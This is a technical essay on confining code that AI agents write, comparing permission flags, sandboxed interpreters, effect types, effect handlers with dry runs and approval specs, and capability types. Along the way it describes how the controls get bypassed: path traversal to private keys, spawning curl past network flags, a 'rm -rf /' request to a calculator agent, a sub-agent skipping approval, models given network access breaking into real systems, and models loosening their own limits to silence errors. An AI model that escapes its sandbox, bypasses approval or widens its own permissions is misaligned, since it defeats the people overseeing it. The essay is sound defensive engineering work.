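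ilo, a language designed for AI agents to write, has flags that look almost the same and a very different default. In the version from May 2026, a program that starts without flags has no restrictions. Adding one flag restricts only the kind of access that it names:

| Flags after `ilo run` | Network | Reading files | Writing files | Starting programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | any | any | any | any |
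| `--allow-net=api.example.com` | one host | any | any | any |
| `--allow-read=/data --allow-write=/tmp` | any | `/data` | `/tmp` | any |
| `--allow-net= --allow-read= --allow-write= --allow-run=` | none | none | none | none |

ilo's guide for operators offers the second row as a recipe for allowing only calls to one API. But the network flag checks ilo's own web functions, and a program under this recipe can still start another program, such as `curl`, that contacts any address. The third row lets a script read everything in `/data` and send it anywhere.

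According to the guide, this choice lets someone add a single flag without breaking a program's other operations, and it keeps older scripts working. These are reasonable aims for trusted scripts, but they mean that ilo has a permission system without default isolation. If an operator forgets a flag in ilo, the script still runs, with access nobody meant to give it, whereas in Deno it would fail.

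### Adding access or removing it

Monty, Pydantic's Python interpreter, starts code with no access, so a forgotten grant causes an error the first time the code needs it. Pydantic argues that the usual approach to sandboxing is backwards because it starts with a complete machine and restricts the network, files and system calls one by one. Anything someone forgets to restrict may let code escape the sandbox.

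The argument is strongest against attempts to restrict ordinary Python from inside. A script can still open files after `open` is removed from the names it can use, because it can get from any Python object to the object's class, from there to the other classes loaded in the process, and from some of those to the operating system. Hermetic's *Threat Model* describes a tool that blocks Python code from inside the same process, and states that it "is not a security boundary". The tool is meant for code that misbehaves without malice.

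The argument is weaker against virtual machines. Docker runs agents in small virtual machines where the agent has administrator rights and can install any package. The inside doesn't need to be locked down, because the machine can reach only the parts of the host that someone shares with it. Access to the host therefore also starts small and expands only when someone grants more, although the default command lets the agent read and change the current folder. Pydantic itself now offers sandboxes with full CPython for code that needs packages.

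A reply that applies to both designs is that the host functions become the attack surface. Suppose the programmer wants the code action to fetch contracts by name:

```python
def read_contract(name: str) -> str:
    return (Path("contracts") / name).read_text()
```

`read_contract` gives the model's code access to every text file that the user can read, even though it looks narrow. `read_contract("../.env")` reads a file outside the folder, and `read_contract("/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519")` ignores the folder completely, because Python drops the first part of a path when the second part starts at the root. Pydantic makes the same distinction, calling `read_customer(id)` a tool and `read_file(path)` a filesystem.

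During the first round of the contest, Pydantic found that visitors could write to a fake secret file on the test server, which other visitors then read and took for the real secret. The interpreter had worked correctly, but the developer who set up the server had misused a file-access object they had written themselves. Docker's virtual machines have a comparable gap. Docker's *Security model* warns that a local tool server, a program that offers extra tools to an agent, runs outside the virtual machine with the host's permissions.

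Starting with no access therefore shortens the list of things to check, though a grant can still be unsafe. For `read_contract`, the programmer could load the contracts first and look up `name` in a dictionary, or use a read-only mount. Monty opens the mounted folder once and carries out every later operation relative to it, so neither `..` nor a link can lead outside. This also closes the gap on line 2 of the contracts script. For code that needs to change files, Pydantic's *Crate monty* describes a mount that keeps all changes in memory and leaves the original files unchanged.

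The interpreter may still have bugs like the one from the first round, so several systems put one boundary inside another. Willison compiled Monty to WebAssembly, so a program that escapes the interpreter still has to escape WebAssembly. Akamai's *An AI agent sandbox for agents that write and run code* describes a similar product, in technical preview, that runs the agent in WebAssembly and the agent's code in a restricted Python or JavaScript runtime inside it. The second boundary doesn't protect against a careless host function, because both boundaries let the call through.

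Monty's host can detect that a snippet is trying to send an email only when the snippet reaches that call. By then, earlier calls may have changed a file or incurred charges for a hundred model answers, and refusing the email doesn't undo either. Better host functions do not fix this problem. Monty can check a snippet's types before running it, but Python's types don't include effects. The host needs types that list effects to determine beforehand which ones a snippet may have.

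## Effect types that list model calls, file writes and commands

A compiler can work out what a snippet may do before any of it runs, as long as the language's designers specify what each basic operation does. They specify, for example, that `readFile` reads files, `ask` calls a model and `exec` runs code. The compiler derives the rest from the calls in the program text.

It keeps the result in an *effect row*, the set of effect names in a function's type. In `summarise : str -> str ! {model}`, the row is `{model}`. A pure function has the empty row, `{}`. Two rules govern rows:

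1. A function's row includes the rows of all the functions it calls.
2. The compiler allows a call only where the caller's row contains the callee's row.

```
row(f) ⊇ row(g₁) ∪ … ∪ row(gₙ)        where f calls g₁, …, gₙ
f may call g only if row(g) ⊆ row(f)
```

Both rules express the same inclusion. The compiler uses rule 1 to infer a row when none is declared, and rule 2 to check a function's body against a declared row. In Ferrule, for example, a function that declares only `fs` cannot call one that needs `net`.

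### The rows of the contracts script

Split into functions, the contracts script might look like this:

```
count(text)      = the number of times "shall" occurs in text
load(folder)     = readFile(p) for every file p in folder
summarise(texts) = ask("Summarise what changed.", texts)
save(summary)    = writeFile("summary.md", summary)
report(folder)   = save(summarise(load(folder)))
main()           = report("contracts")
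                   exec(ask("Write code that prints a table of the changes."))
```

Suppose the language has six effects: `read`, `write`, `net`, `model`, `print` and `command`, the last for starting another program. The rows then follow from the bottom up:

| Function | What it calls | Row |
|---|---|---|
| `count` | nothing that has an effect | `{}` |
| `load` | `readFile` | `{read}` |
| `summarise` | `ask` | `{model}` |
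| `save` | `writeFile` | `{write}` |
| `report` | `load`, `summarise`, `save` | `{read, model, write}` |
| `main` | `report`, `ask`, `exec` | `{read, write, net, model, print, command}` |

The last row contains everything because of `exec`. When the compiler processes `main`, the model has not yet written the code that `exec` will run, so the compiler has to assume that the code may do anything.

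A runtime can avoid this by compiling the model's code when it arrives and comparing its row with a limit that the programmer set. The code action only needs `{print}`. Code that calls the model a hundred times and then sends an email has the row `{model, net}`, so the compiler rejects it before it makes the first call.

A row lists every effect a function may have, whether or not a given run has them all. If `report` saved the summary only when a price had changed, its row would still contain `write`. The compiler therefore rejects some programs that would do no harm. But a program it accepts has no effect outside its row, provided the designers described the basic operations correctly.

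A hosted model is a network service, so `ask` could have the row `{net}`. A separate `model` effect lets a programmer allow model calls while refusing all other web requests. It can't block model calls while allowing other web requests, because a function with `net` can send a request straight to a model provider's address, and the compiler treats that like any other web request. A row therefore rules out model calls only if it lacks both `model` and `net`.

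### Languages with an effect for model calls

Mark Edmondson created AILANG for AI models to write code in, and AI agents wrote its compiler. In December 2025, AILANG's *Effect System* listed five effects: `IO` for the console, `FS` for files, `Net`, `Clock`, and `Env` for environment variables. By June 2026, the language had reached version 0.20.1, and Ted Neward's catalogue of languages designed for AI listed an `AI` effect beside `IO`, `FS`, `Net` and `Clock`.

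A function declares its row after its return type:

```
func showSummary() -> () ! {IO} {
  let text = readFile("summary.md");   -- compile error: needs FS
  println(text)
}
```

Adding `FS` to the row makes this compile, but the person who runs the program must also grant both effects:

```
ailang run --caps IO,FS --entry showSummary report.ail
```

The code's author chooses which effects to list in the row, but whoever launches the program decides which to grant. If a model adds `Net` to a row to silence a compiler error, the program compiles but still can't use the network under this command. AILANG calls these grants capabilities, although they are named permissions for the whole run, like Deno's flags, rather than values that code passes around. The option `--caps ALL` grants everything, and the documentation reserves it for development.

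*Programming Languages for AI, not Humans* (Edmondson, 2026) also shows an effect row with a limit, `! {IO @limit=3, FS}`, which lets a function print at most three times. A limit would be more useful on model calls, since they cost money.

AILANG's maturity is hard to judge from its own site. One documentation page described the language as "production-ready for many use cases", while the home page described it as experimental and warned that its syntax may change. AILANG had 110 releases by June 2026 but only 26 stars on GitHub, so probably few people outside the project have tested its checks.

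Alasdair Allan's Vera is also meant for models to write. In Vera, a model call has the effect `Inference`, and every function must have an effects clause, even if it is just `pure`. One example function searches the web and has a model summarise the results. It declares `effects(<Http, Inference>)`, and any function that calls it must permit both effects. In June 2026 Ted Neward described Vera, then at about version 0.0.157, as usable, with open questions about memory management around model calls.

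### Sailfin's package manifest

Sailfin, a language for systems programming, also sets limits for whole packages, which it calls capsules. Each capsule has a manifest, `capsule.toml`, that lists the effects its functions may declare. Suppose a Sailfin version of the contracts script used a package for formatting dates, and an attacker published a new version that uploads its input. According to the Sailfin README, the compiler reports:

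- E0400 if the formatting function sends a web request without declaring `![net]`
- E0403 if it declares `![net]` but the package's manifest doesn't list `net`
- E0402 if a function in the script calls it without declaring `![net]` as well

An attacker who controls the package can add `net` to both the function and the manifest. The user's protection is then E0402, which appears in the user's own code unless the calling function already declares `net` for another reason.

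Sailfin's language specification, *Effect System*, describes three gaps in the checks. The cross-package check doesn't yet cover calls written as `mod.fn()`, so the compiler would miss the upload if the script called `dates.format(...)`. The manifest check doesn't apply to a file outside any capsule, or to a capsule whose manifest has no list. An environment variable can also turn effect errors into warnings during a build, or switch them off.

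Sailfin enforces the effects `io`, `net` and `clock`. It has reserved the name `model`, but nothing detects model calls yet, and the Sailfin roadmap schedules the model-calling library for after version 1.0. Until then, a call to a hosted model counts only as a use of `net`.

The project's pages are inconsistent about how many of these checks work. A tutorial, Sailfin's *The Effect System*, lists the check on callers as planned, and an introduction to Sailfin describes all enforcement as future work. The README and the specification are probably right, because they are more detailed and name the error for each check. But Sailfin had not reached version 1.0 in May 2026, so a program that depends on one of these checks should include a test that the compiler rejects the forbidden call.

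### Effects that nobody writes down

A compiler can use rule 1 to compute rows, so a language doesn't have to make programmers write them. Leijen's Koka infers both types and effects. *Per-Package Compile Time Sandboxing*, a proposal on the Mojo programming language's forum, goes further, since programmers wouldn't write effects in ordinary code. The compiler would infer them for every function, and developers would only set upper limits for a function, a package or a dependency.

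The proposal has two effects, `fs` and `net`, each with three levels:

| Level | What a function may do with files |
|---|---|
| `none` | nothing |
| `low` | use files only through methods of the objects it receives as arguments |
| `high` | anything |

A function that receives an open log file and appends a line needs only `low`. If it receives a path and opens the file itself, it needs `high`. The limit for a dependency covers only the functions that a project calls. For example, a project that never calls a text-search library's file-search function can still hold the library to `fs = "low"`.

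The compiler would treat any code it can't analyse as having every effect. This includes code that starts another program, calls a library in another language or contains assembly. When code writes through a pointer, the compiler often can't tell what the pointer refers to. Treating every such write as having all effects would be safe, but according to the proposal, most functions would then never qualify for `none`.

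A forum user objected that language models go for quick fixes and would soon learn that `fs=high,net=high` makes errors disappear. This is a good objection if the model can edit the limits, but a much weaker one if the limits are in a file the model can't change or in a launch command like AILANG's. The design is only a proposal, and it has no separate effect for model calls.

Inference reduces the amount of code to write, which matters less when a model writes it. The developer Armin Ronacher notes that many of today's languages gave up other things for brevity because their designers assumed typing was laborious. Vera requires everything to be written out, so a reviewer can read a function's effects in its first lines without running a tool.

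### Functions that take on the effects of their arguments

`map` applies a function to every item in a list, so its effects depend on that function. `map(count, texts)` only computes, while `map(summarise, texts)` calls the model once for each contract. If `map` had the row `{}`, the compiler would have to reject `map(summarise, texts)`. If its row listed every effect, a function that used `map` to count words would appear able to delete files.

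*Effect polymorphism* solves this by putting a variable in the row:

```
map : (a -> b ! e, list of a) -> list of b ! e
```

`a` and `b` stand for any types, and `e` stands for any row. At each call the compiler fills in `e` from the function passed to `map`, so the same definition of `map` has the row `{}` in `map(count, texts)` and `{model}` in `map(summarise, texts)`. AILANG's documentation has a similar function, `twice[e]`, which runs its argument twice and has the same effects as that argument.

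A row can also combine names with a variable. A function that writes a line to a log and then runs `f` has the row `{write | e}`, where `e` stands for the effects of `f`. If `f` also writes files, `write` occurs twice. Tang and Lindley (2025), in *Rows and Capabilities as Modal Effects*, explain that some languages treat a row as a set and drop the repeat, while Koka keeps it. Keeping the repeat makes no difference for permissions, but it matters once a handler can remove an effect from a row, because the handler might remove one `write` and leave the other.

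Sailfin doesn't have effect polymorphism yet, though it is planned. For now, a function written inside another takes on the outer function's declared effects. A function that declares `![io]` can therefore pass `map` an inner function that reads files, but a pure function can't.

### Limiting an agent through the type of its answer

Haskell reached much the same result without rows. A function of type `String -> Int` cannot read a file and use its contents, because reading a file produces a value of type `IO String`, and anything that uses the result must have an `IO` type too. Zhou and colleagues build on this in ELBA, their Haskell library for agents, which adds one function:

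```haskell
agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t
```

`Defs` lists the functions and types that the model's code may use, `Prompt` is the request, and `t` is the type that the surrounding program expects. As in LACUNA, the model's code runs only if it has that type, and type errors go back to the model.

Their simplest example is a calculator that anyone can use over the web. It might look like this:

```haskell
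calculate :: String -> Int
calculate question = agent defs ("Compute: " ++ question)
```

If a visitor asks the model to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5, the model may write code that calls `system "rm -rf /"` before returning 120. But `system` has an `IO` type, so the code doesn't have type `Int`, and ELBA rejects it without running any of it. LACUNA's ordinary checks would accept such code, because Scala's ordinary types don't record effects.

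In Haskell, an `Int` expression can still divide by zero or run forever, so Zhou and colleagues' claim that the type also rules out exceptions is too strong for that language.

ELBA's types also leave out model calls. `calculate` has the type of a pure function, yet every use sends the question to a model provider and costs money. A setting limits how deeply agents can call further agents, but not how many calls a loop makes. To control spending or keep text away from the provider, a programmer would need a separate effect for model calls, as in AILANG and Vera.

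### The bibliography agent

An agent usually needs some effects. Zhou and colleagues describe one that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. The programmer defines a new effect type, `BibIO`, with three operations. In simplified form:

```haskell
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
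appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

A `DOI` identifies a paper, and `()` means that an operation returns no useful value. The programmer then calls `agent` with the target type `BibIO ()`. The model's code can combine the three operations with any pure code, for example to sort the results by year and keep the earliest. It can't call the standard `writeFile`, because that function has an `IO` type instead of a `BibIO` type.

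`Trusted` stops the model from passing an invented entry to `appendToBibFile`, which the effect type alone wouldn't prevent. The library hides the function that creates `Trusted` values, so the model's code can get one only from `dblpFetchBib`.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 topics with Claude Sonnet 5. An ordinary agent with a web-search tool got the authors, year or DOI wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA's agent made no such mistakes in 925. The types can't ensure that a citation is relevant to the topic, and the test didn't measure relevance.

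Code that the model writes may call `agent` again, for instance to look at a search result before deciding what to do next:

```haskell
do hits <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   bib  <- dblpFetchBib (head hits)
   agent bibLib ("Continue. The first result was " ++ show bib)
```

The inner call is a step in a `BibIO` program, so Haskell infers that its target type is `BibIO ()`. The new agent therefore gets the same three operations. The outer code can give it fewer operations by asking for a plain `String`, but it can't give it more, because a step of type `IO ()` wouldn't compile there.

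Type inference can also make the limit too loose. The main part of a Haskell program has an `IO` type, so if a programmer calls `agent` directly there and writes no narrower type, Haskell infers `IO`. The model's code may then use `writeFile`. ELBA isolates an agent only as much as the surrounding code does, so the programmer has to choose a narrow type at the top.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any limit the language's types place on ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. Their proof replaces each `agent` call with an ordinary function that gets code from an arbitrary source, checks its type and runs it. Because the source is arbitrary, the result holds even if the model is hostile.

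The proof assumes that Haskell's types tell the truth, and standard Haskell has exceptions to that. `unsafePerformIO` turns an `IO` value into an ordinary one:

```haskell
unsafePerformIO (system "rm -rf /" >> return 120) :: Int
```

This expression has type `Int` but still deletes the files. Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language that programmers select with a compiler flag, excludes `unsafePerformIO` and similar functions. Unless the model's code is restricted to Safe Haskell, the calculator is no safer than one written in Scala.

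### Which files

The row of `report` is `{read, model, write}`. A program that reads the user's private keys, sends them to the model provider and overwrites every contract has the same row. AILANG's effect names are broader, because `FS` covers both reading and writing.

Some languages use more specific effect names. Sema's *Effects Catalog* separates `fs.read` from other uses of files and calls the model effect `model.invoke`. Sailfin plans names such as `io.fs.read`. Until those are available, its tutorial suggests that programmers use comments to mark functions that only read. None of these names identifies which file is used or which text goes to the model. *LLMEffect* (Sen, 2026), a student project, proposes adding security labels to the data in model calls.

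A programmer can write a narrower operation, as in `BibIO`, or require a token for a particular folder, which ELBA also supports. Adding more names to the effect row won't limit writes to one folder, because the path is often unknown at compile time. In `writeFile(answer.path, answer.text)`, the path comes from the model's answer at run time, so the program can't check it against the permitted folder until it is about to write.

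## Handlers that decide what a requested action does

A handler can check a path that the model supplies at run time, because it receives the request, including the actual path and text, just before the write would happen.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the contracts script saves its summary and then prints a message:

```
writeFile("summary.md", summary)
print("Saved.")
```

When the program reaches `writeFile`, it pauses. The runtime finds the nearest surrounding handler with an entry for `writeFile` and passes it the request, with its path and text, and a function that runs the rest of the computation, here the `print` line. *Programming with Algebraic Effects and Handlers* (Bauer and Pretnar, 2012), which describes the language Eff, calls this function the continuation and writes it `k`. The handler resumes the program by calling `k` with whatever value `writeFile` should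 appear to have returned.

In a notation close to Eff's, four handlers for the same request could be:

```
Real   = handler { writeFile(path, text), k → disk.write(path, text); k("ok") }
DryRun = handler { writeFile(path, text), k → k("ok") }
Record = handler { writeFile(path, text), k → log(path); disk.write(path, text); k("ok") }
Refuse = handler { writeFile(path, text), k → "refused" }
```

| Handler | `summary.md` afterwards | What the user sees |
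|---|---|---|
| `Real` | the new summary | `Saved.` |
| `DryRun` | unchanged | `Saved.` |
| `Record` | the new summary, plus a line in a log | `Saved.` |
| `Refuse` | unchanged | nothing, because the handler never calls `k` |

Under `DryRun`, the program prints `Saved.` even though it saved nothing. The two lines of the script are the same in all four cases, so a reader can't tell from them which handler is in place.

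A handler can also call `k` more than once. In one of Bauer and Pretnar's examples, a program picks 10 or 20 and then subtracts 0 or 5. The handler runs the rest of the program with both answers to each choice and collects all four results: 10, 5, 20 and 15. A handler for model calls could try several answers in the same way, but if the rest of the program sends an email, it would send one for every answer.

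Some languages therefore limit what a handler can do with `k`. Raviola, Giannini and Dagnino (2026), in *A monadic interpreter and type-and-effect checker*, implement a small language in which the handler never receives `k`. The programmer marks each entry as "continue" or "stop", and the language continues or stops the computation accordingly.

### Handlers around handlers

If the nearest handler has no entry for a request, the request passes to the next one out. Requests that a handler makes itself also go outward, so a handler can check a request and pass it on:

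```
OnlySummary = handler {
  writeFile(path, text), k →
    if path == "summary.md" then k(writeFile(path, text))
    else "refused: " + path
}
```

The inner `writeFile` is a new request. If the next enclosing handler is `Real`, it writes the summary to disk, and if it is `DryRun`, it writes nothing. `OnlySummary` enforces the path limit that an effect row could not express. It compares only names, so if `summary.md` is a link, the handler that writes to disk must still not follow it.

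When no handler intercepts a request, Eff's built-in channel for input and output prints to the real terminal. This default is wrong for isolation, because a programmer who forgets the handler gives the code real access. An operation that a programmer defines without such a default only produces an error if no handler intercepts it. Default isolation requires every unhandled operation to produce an error, with the host supplying the outermost handler.

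The code must also be unable to bypass the handlers. *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (Wang, 2025) provides handlers for model calls as ordinary Python code. Wang's goal is to make scripts tidier and faster, not to secure them, and a script that uses these handlers can still bypass them by calling Python's built-in `open`. In an interpreter such as Monty, by contrast, code can reach a file only by sending a request to the host.

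### Dry runs

`DryRun` is inaccurate when a program reads back a file it has written. If the program writes the summary and then reads it to count the words, the dry run reads last week's summary, or finds no file, instead of reading the new text. From then on, it behaves differently from the real run.

Plotkin and Pretnar (2013), in *Handling Algebraic Effects*, call a handler that makes this mistake incorrect. They describe each kind of effect by its operations and a set of equations, which a correct handler must satisfy. For stored data, one equation states that a read after a write returns what the program wrote. Code that runs under an incorrect handler has no meaning in their theory. They still let programmers define any handler, and they show that checking correctness can be undecidable, which means that no algorithm settles every case.

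A better dry run remembers the writes:

```
Staged = handler {
  writeFile(path, text), k → pending[path] = text; k("ok")
  readFile(path), k        → if path in pending then k(pending[path])
                             else k(readFile(path))
}
```

Bauer and Pretnar describe a handler of this kind for a variable. It keeps changes in a temporary copy, answers later reads from that copy, and stores the final value only if the code finishes normally. In their example, the code sets the variable to 23 and then raises an exception carrying three times its value. The exception carries 69, so the read returned the pending 23, but the variable never changes. For files, the host could show `pending` to a person and then write the changes or drop them.

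A dry run of a model call also needs an answer, which Wang's replay handler takes from a recording. With such a handler, the contracts script could run in a test without paying for a model or sending it a contract. The recording holds only the answers the model gave at the time, so the test can't show what the script would do with a different answer.

The choice of handler also affects speed. Wang's usual handler for model calls returns a placeholder immediately, so several calls can run at the same time. On three number puzzles, the same search script took 34 to 37 seconds with this handler and 412 to 465 seconds with one that waited for each answer.

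A dry-run handler leaves the file unchanged, whatever anyone has told the model. In September 2026, Anthropic described tests in which the prompts told Claude models that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the models connected, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic believes working isolation would have prevented this.

Many agents work through shell commands, whose file changes don't pass through a handler in the language. Two projects do the dry run in the operating system instead. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes giving each attempt at a task, or branch, its own view of the files and processes, so that an agent can try several fixes at once, keep one and discard the others. An agent may create a branch at every reasoning step, so creating one has to take less than a millisecond.

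*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them. Its tests include 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly does damage, such as deleting source files. None of the four coding agents tested without YoloFS reliably prevented the damage. Claude Code avoided it in only one task, by decompiling the program first and asking the user. With YoloFS, even when the agent accepted the damage, the changes stayed visible and the user could still reject them. A filesystem can hold back changes to files, but not a message that the same command has already sent.

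### Effects that disappear from the type

Putting a handler around code changes the code's effect row:

```
row after handling = (ε \ H) ∪ ε_h
```

`ε` is the effect row of the code inside the handler, `H` is the set of effects the handler has entries for, and `ε_h` is the effect row of those entries. The compiler removes the effects in `H` from `ε` and adds those in `ε_h`.

| Handler around the file write | `ε` | `H` | `ε_h` | Row afterwards |
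|---|---|---|---|---|
| `DryRun` | `{write}` | `{write}` | `{}` | `{}` |
| `OnlySummary` | `{write}` | `{write}` | `{write}` | `{write}` |
| one that uploads the text instead | `{write}` | `{write}` | `{net}` | `{net}` |

The empty row for `DryRun` correctly describes its access, because the code can't write. But `count`, which only counts words, has the same row, so the row alone doesn't distinguish a function that never requests a write from one that makes a forbidden request and gets a simulated answer.

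Rules broken in a dry run matter even though simulated writes harm nobody, because a dry run is usually a rehearsal. When a team removes the handler and runs the agent for real, the same writes break the same rules for real. The compiler would catch an undeclared write at that point, but not a declared write that comes too early, because a row doesn't specify the order of effects.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, present a language for agents whose compiler keeps two records. One is the usual row, which they call the escaping row. The other is a *request summary*, which describes every sequence of requests the code might make, including those that a handler intercepts. Handling changes the summary too:

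```
summary after handling = pref(A ∥ A_h*)
```

`A` stands for the sequences the code may request, and `A_h` for the sequences the handler's entries may request. The star allows the entries to run any number of times, and `∥` mixes their requests with the code's in any order. `pref` adds every shorter beginning of each sequence, because a handler may stop the code early. The formula never removes an operation from the summary.

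### Approval before any write

Tan and colleagues' main example is a program that reviews a code repository. An agent reads the source and proposes a patch, the program asks a person to approve it, and only then does it apply the patch. Two rules, called specs, govern the requests:

```
spec ReviewOnly    = +Agentic.infer & +Repo.read;
spec ApprovedApply = Approval.request >> Repo.apply;
```

`ReviewOnly` lets the reviewing agent call a model and read the repository, and forbids everything else. Under `ApprovedApply`, every write to the repository needs an earlier approval request. With comments added, the step that applies the patch looks like this:

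```
flow apply(patch: Patch) -> unit
  ![Approval.request, Repo.apply]        // the escaping row
  ~ ApprovedApply                        // the spec it must obey
{
  if perform Approval.request(patch) {   // true if the person agrees
    perform Repo.apply(patch);           // request the write
  }
}

let DryRun = handler { Repo.apply(patch) => { resume; } };
```

`perform` requests an action, and `resume` continues the program without carrying out that action. An ETAS handler can resume at most once, so it can't run the rest of the program more than once.

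Small edits show what the summary adds to the row:

| Version | Escaping row | Requests in order | Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| `apply(patch)` | approval, write | approval, then perhaps a write | accepts |
| `apply(patch) with DryRun` | approval | approval, then perhaps a write | accepts |
| the write moved before the approval request | approval, write | write, then approval | rejects |
| the reviewer, with a write added under `DryRun` | read | includes a write | rejects |

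The last two edits leave the escaping row unchanged, so a compiler that checked only rows would accept both.

Keeping the dry run in a handler also avoids a problem that one user reported with the coding tool aider. The user wanted to see a patch without applying it, but the option for showing changes also applied them, and adding the dry-run option produced no patch. In the ETAS program, the patch is an ordinary value, so the program can show it no matter which handler receives the write.

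To check a spec, the compiler turns it into a small table of states. For `ApprovedApply` the table is:

| State | After an approval request | After a write |
|---|---|---|
| not asked | asked | violation |
| asked | asked | asked |
| violation | violation | violation |

The compiler starts at "not asked" and follows every sequence in the summary to see where it can end. There are three possible verdicts:

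| What the code may request | Possible end states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| approval, then perhaps a write | asked | proved, so the program needs no check of the order while it runs |
| a write, then approval | violation | rejected |
| one order or the other, depending on a value known only at run time | asked, violation | accepted with a runtime monitor |

The monitor tracks the current state while the program runs. If the program requests a write while the state is "not asked", the monitor stops the program with an error before any handler or the host receives the request.

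When one function calls another, the second function's requests also count toward the first one's spec. Tan and colleagues cite a bug in the coding agent Goose that such a rule addresses. A user's session required approval for sensitive tools, but a second agent started by that session ran in automatic mode and never asked for approval. If both agents were part of one ETAS program, the second agent's requests would count toward the first one's spec.

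`ApprovedApply` is weaker than its name suggests, because it requires only that the program request approval. If a programmer deletes the `if` that checks the answer, the program can write after a refusal and still satisfy the spec. One request also covers every later write, even of a different patch. ETAS leaves these checks to the host, which looks at the actual arguments and the history of the run before it carries out a write. Neither the spec nor the host's checks help if the person approves everything without reading it.

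### ETAS's guarantee and its tests

At run time, a request in ETAS goes through these steps:

1. Every active monitor checks the operation against its spec.
2. If a surrounding handler has an entry for the operation, the runtime records the request and runs the entry.
3. If no handler has one, the operation must be in the function's declared row, and the host must approve the arguments. The host then carries out the action, and the runtime records both the request and the *commit*, meaning the real action.

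A dry run therefore leaves a record of the write request without a commit, and a real run leaves both.

Tan and colleagues prove that no run can make a sequence of requests that its spec forbids, whether the compiler proved the order in advance or left a monitor to check it at run time. They also prove that the host commits only operations in the escaping row, and that a handler cannot erase a request from the record or get an action past the host's checks. The proof assumes only that the model returns a value of the expected type, so it holds even if the model is hostile.

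The proof assumes that the host mediates every action and that every host operation reports all its effects. If a permitted tool starts another program and that program deletes a folder, the ETAS record contains only the request to run the tool.

Tan and colleagues wrote a coding agent in ETAS and tested only the part that decides whether to read a file or search the source, using 10 scenarios with scripted model replies and tool results. Four scenarios finished normally and six stopped where they should have. The local handlers answered all 19 requests correctly. These were 12 model calls, five file reads and two searches. None was a write, so the scenarios didn't test the rule about approval.

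Six short programs did test it. The compiler accepted the two correct ones, with and without the dry-run handler, and rejected four altered versions:

- one with no approval request
- one that asked after the write
- one with a simulated write under a read-only spec
- one with a write missing from its declared row

None of the six required a runtime monitor, so they did not test that part of the design. In a separate Python model, the state tables for 384 specs agreed with a direct check of the rules on every sequence of up to six requests. This is good evidence that the method for building the tables is right, though it doesn't test the compiler. The paper's larger experiments concern speed, token use and self-improvement.

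### Handlers that carry a safety proof

ETAS relies on the host to carry out the checks. *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (McCann, 2026) instead requires a handler to come with a proof that the checks take place. McCann works at Mashin, which sells a system for AI workflows. He wrote the proofs in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. They cover 454 theorems in about 12,000 lines and leave no step unproved.

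In McCann's model, a program can affect the outside world only through 14 kinds of request, among them model calls, file operations and commands. A wrapper turns any handler `h` into a governed one:

```
governed(h)(request) =
    if every check passes:
        result = h(request)
        record the action
        return result
    else:
        loop forever
```

The wrapper checks trust and permission, among other things, before each request. A run is *safe* if no action happens before a check has passed. However, in the version of this definition printed in McCann's companion paper, *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026), one passed check makes all later actions count as safe.

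A `GovernedHandler` is a record containing a handler and a proof of safety. McCann contrasts this with Plotkin and Pretnar's approach, in which any function of the right type can be a handler, and states that a handler that skips the checks cannot get into such a record. But the proof covers the wrapped handler, and McCann also proves that wrapping makes every handler safe. Any handler can therefore go in the record. The protection comes from the wrapper, so a program must never run a handler without it.

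"Safe" also means less here than in ordinary speech, since even a policy that allows every action satisfies the definition. The companion paper proves that when every check passes, the program performs the same actions and returns the same result as it would without the wrapper.

A refused request never returns, because the formal model represents refusal as an endless loop. This keeps the proofs simple, but as McCann acknowledges, it can hide that a refusal took place. The real system has to detect refusals with a timeout. ETAS instead stops with an error and records the refusal.

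The theorems describe a model of the system. To check that the model matches the software, McCann generates code from the Rocq definitions and compares it with the running system on random inputs. An early round of tests found a bug in the permission code on the 188th input, and more than 70,000 inputs since then have produced no disagreement. The code that links the generated program to the rest of the system is still unverified.

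Mashin does not isolate model calls by default. It has six trust levels, from "Untrusted" to "System". A program at the lowest level can't access files or the network directly, but it may still call a model. An unreviewed program can therefore send its data to the model provider and run up charges, unless another of the wrapper's checks blocks the call.

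## Capabilities tracked in types

`OnlySummary`, the handler that permits writes to a single path, compares the path in every write request with `"summary.md"`. A capability makes that comparison unnecessary, because the object itself stands for one file:

```
save(out, summary) = out.write(summary)
```

`save` can change the file behind `out` and no other, a limit that its effect row, `{write}`, would leave out.

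This works only if code has no other route to the file, such as Python's `open`. Devriese and colleagues call a language capability-safe if code can cause effects only by calling methods on objects and can't forge a reference to an object. The language must also exclude global variables that any code can change, because one might hold a powerful object.

A holder can pass on a narrower permission than its own. Devriese and colleagues give the example of a web page that shows an untrusted advertisement. The ad has to change its own part of the page but must not touch the rest, so the page gives it a wrapper around that part. In shortened form:

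```
rnode(node, d) = object {
  setProp(id, v) = node.setProp(id, v)
  getChild(id)   = rnode(node.getChild(id), d + 1)
  parent()       = if d <= 0 then error else rnode(node.parent(), d - 1)
}
```

`d` is the number of levels the holder may climb. The ad starts with `d` at 0, so calling `parent()` fails immediately. If the ad moves down to a child, `d` rises to 1, and the ad can climb back only to where it started. The wrapper also wraps every node it returns, so the ad never gets an unwrapped node. A programmer could likewise wrap a contract in an object that has a `read` method but no `write` method.

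### Capture sets

A capability can hide inside another value:

```scala
val note = (s: String) => out.write(s)
```

Any code that receives `note` can write to the file, but in most languages `note` has the same type as a function that ignores its argument. With capture checking, an optional extension of Scala 3, a value's type includes its *capture set*, the list of capabilities the value may use.

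| Type | What a value of this type may use |
|---|---|
| `String ->{out} Unit` | `out` |
| `String -> Unit` | no capability, so the function is pure |
| `String => Unit` | any capability |
| `Logger^{out}` | `out`; the same notation for a value that isn't a function |
| `Logger^` | any capability |

`Unit` means a function returns nothing useful. The compiler finds a function's capture set by collecting every capability its body uses. Like an effect row, the set is an upper limit on the capabilities the function can use.

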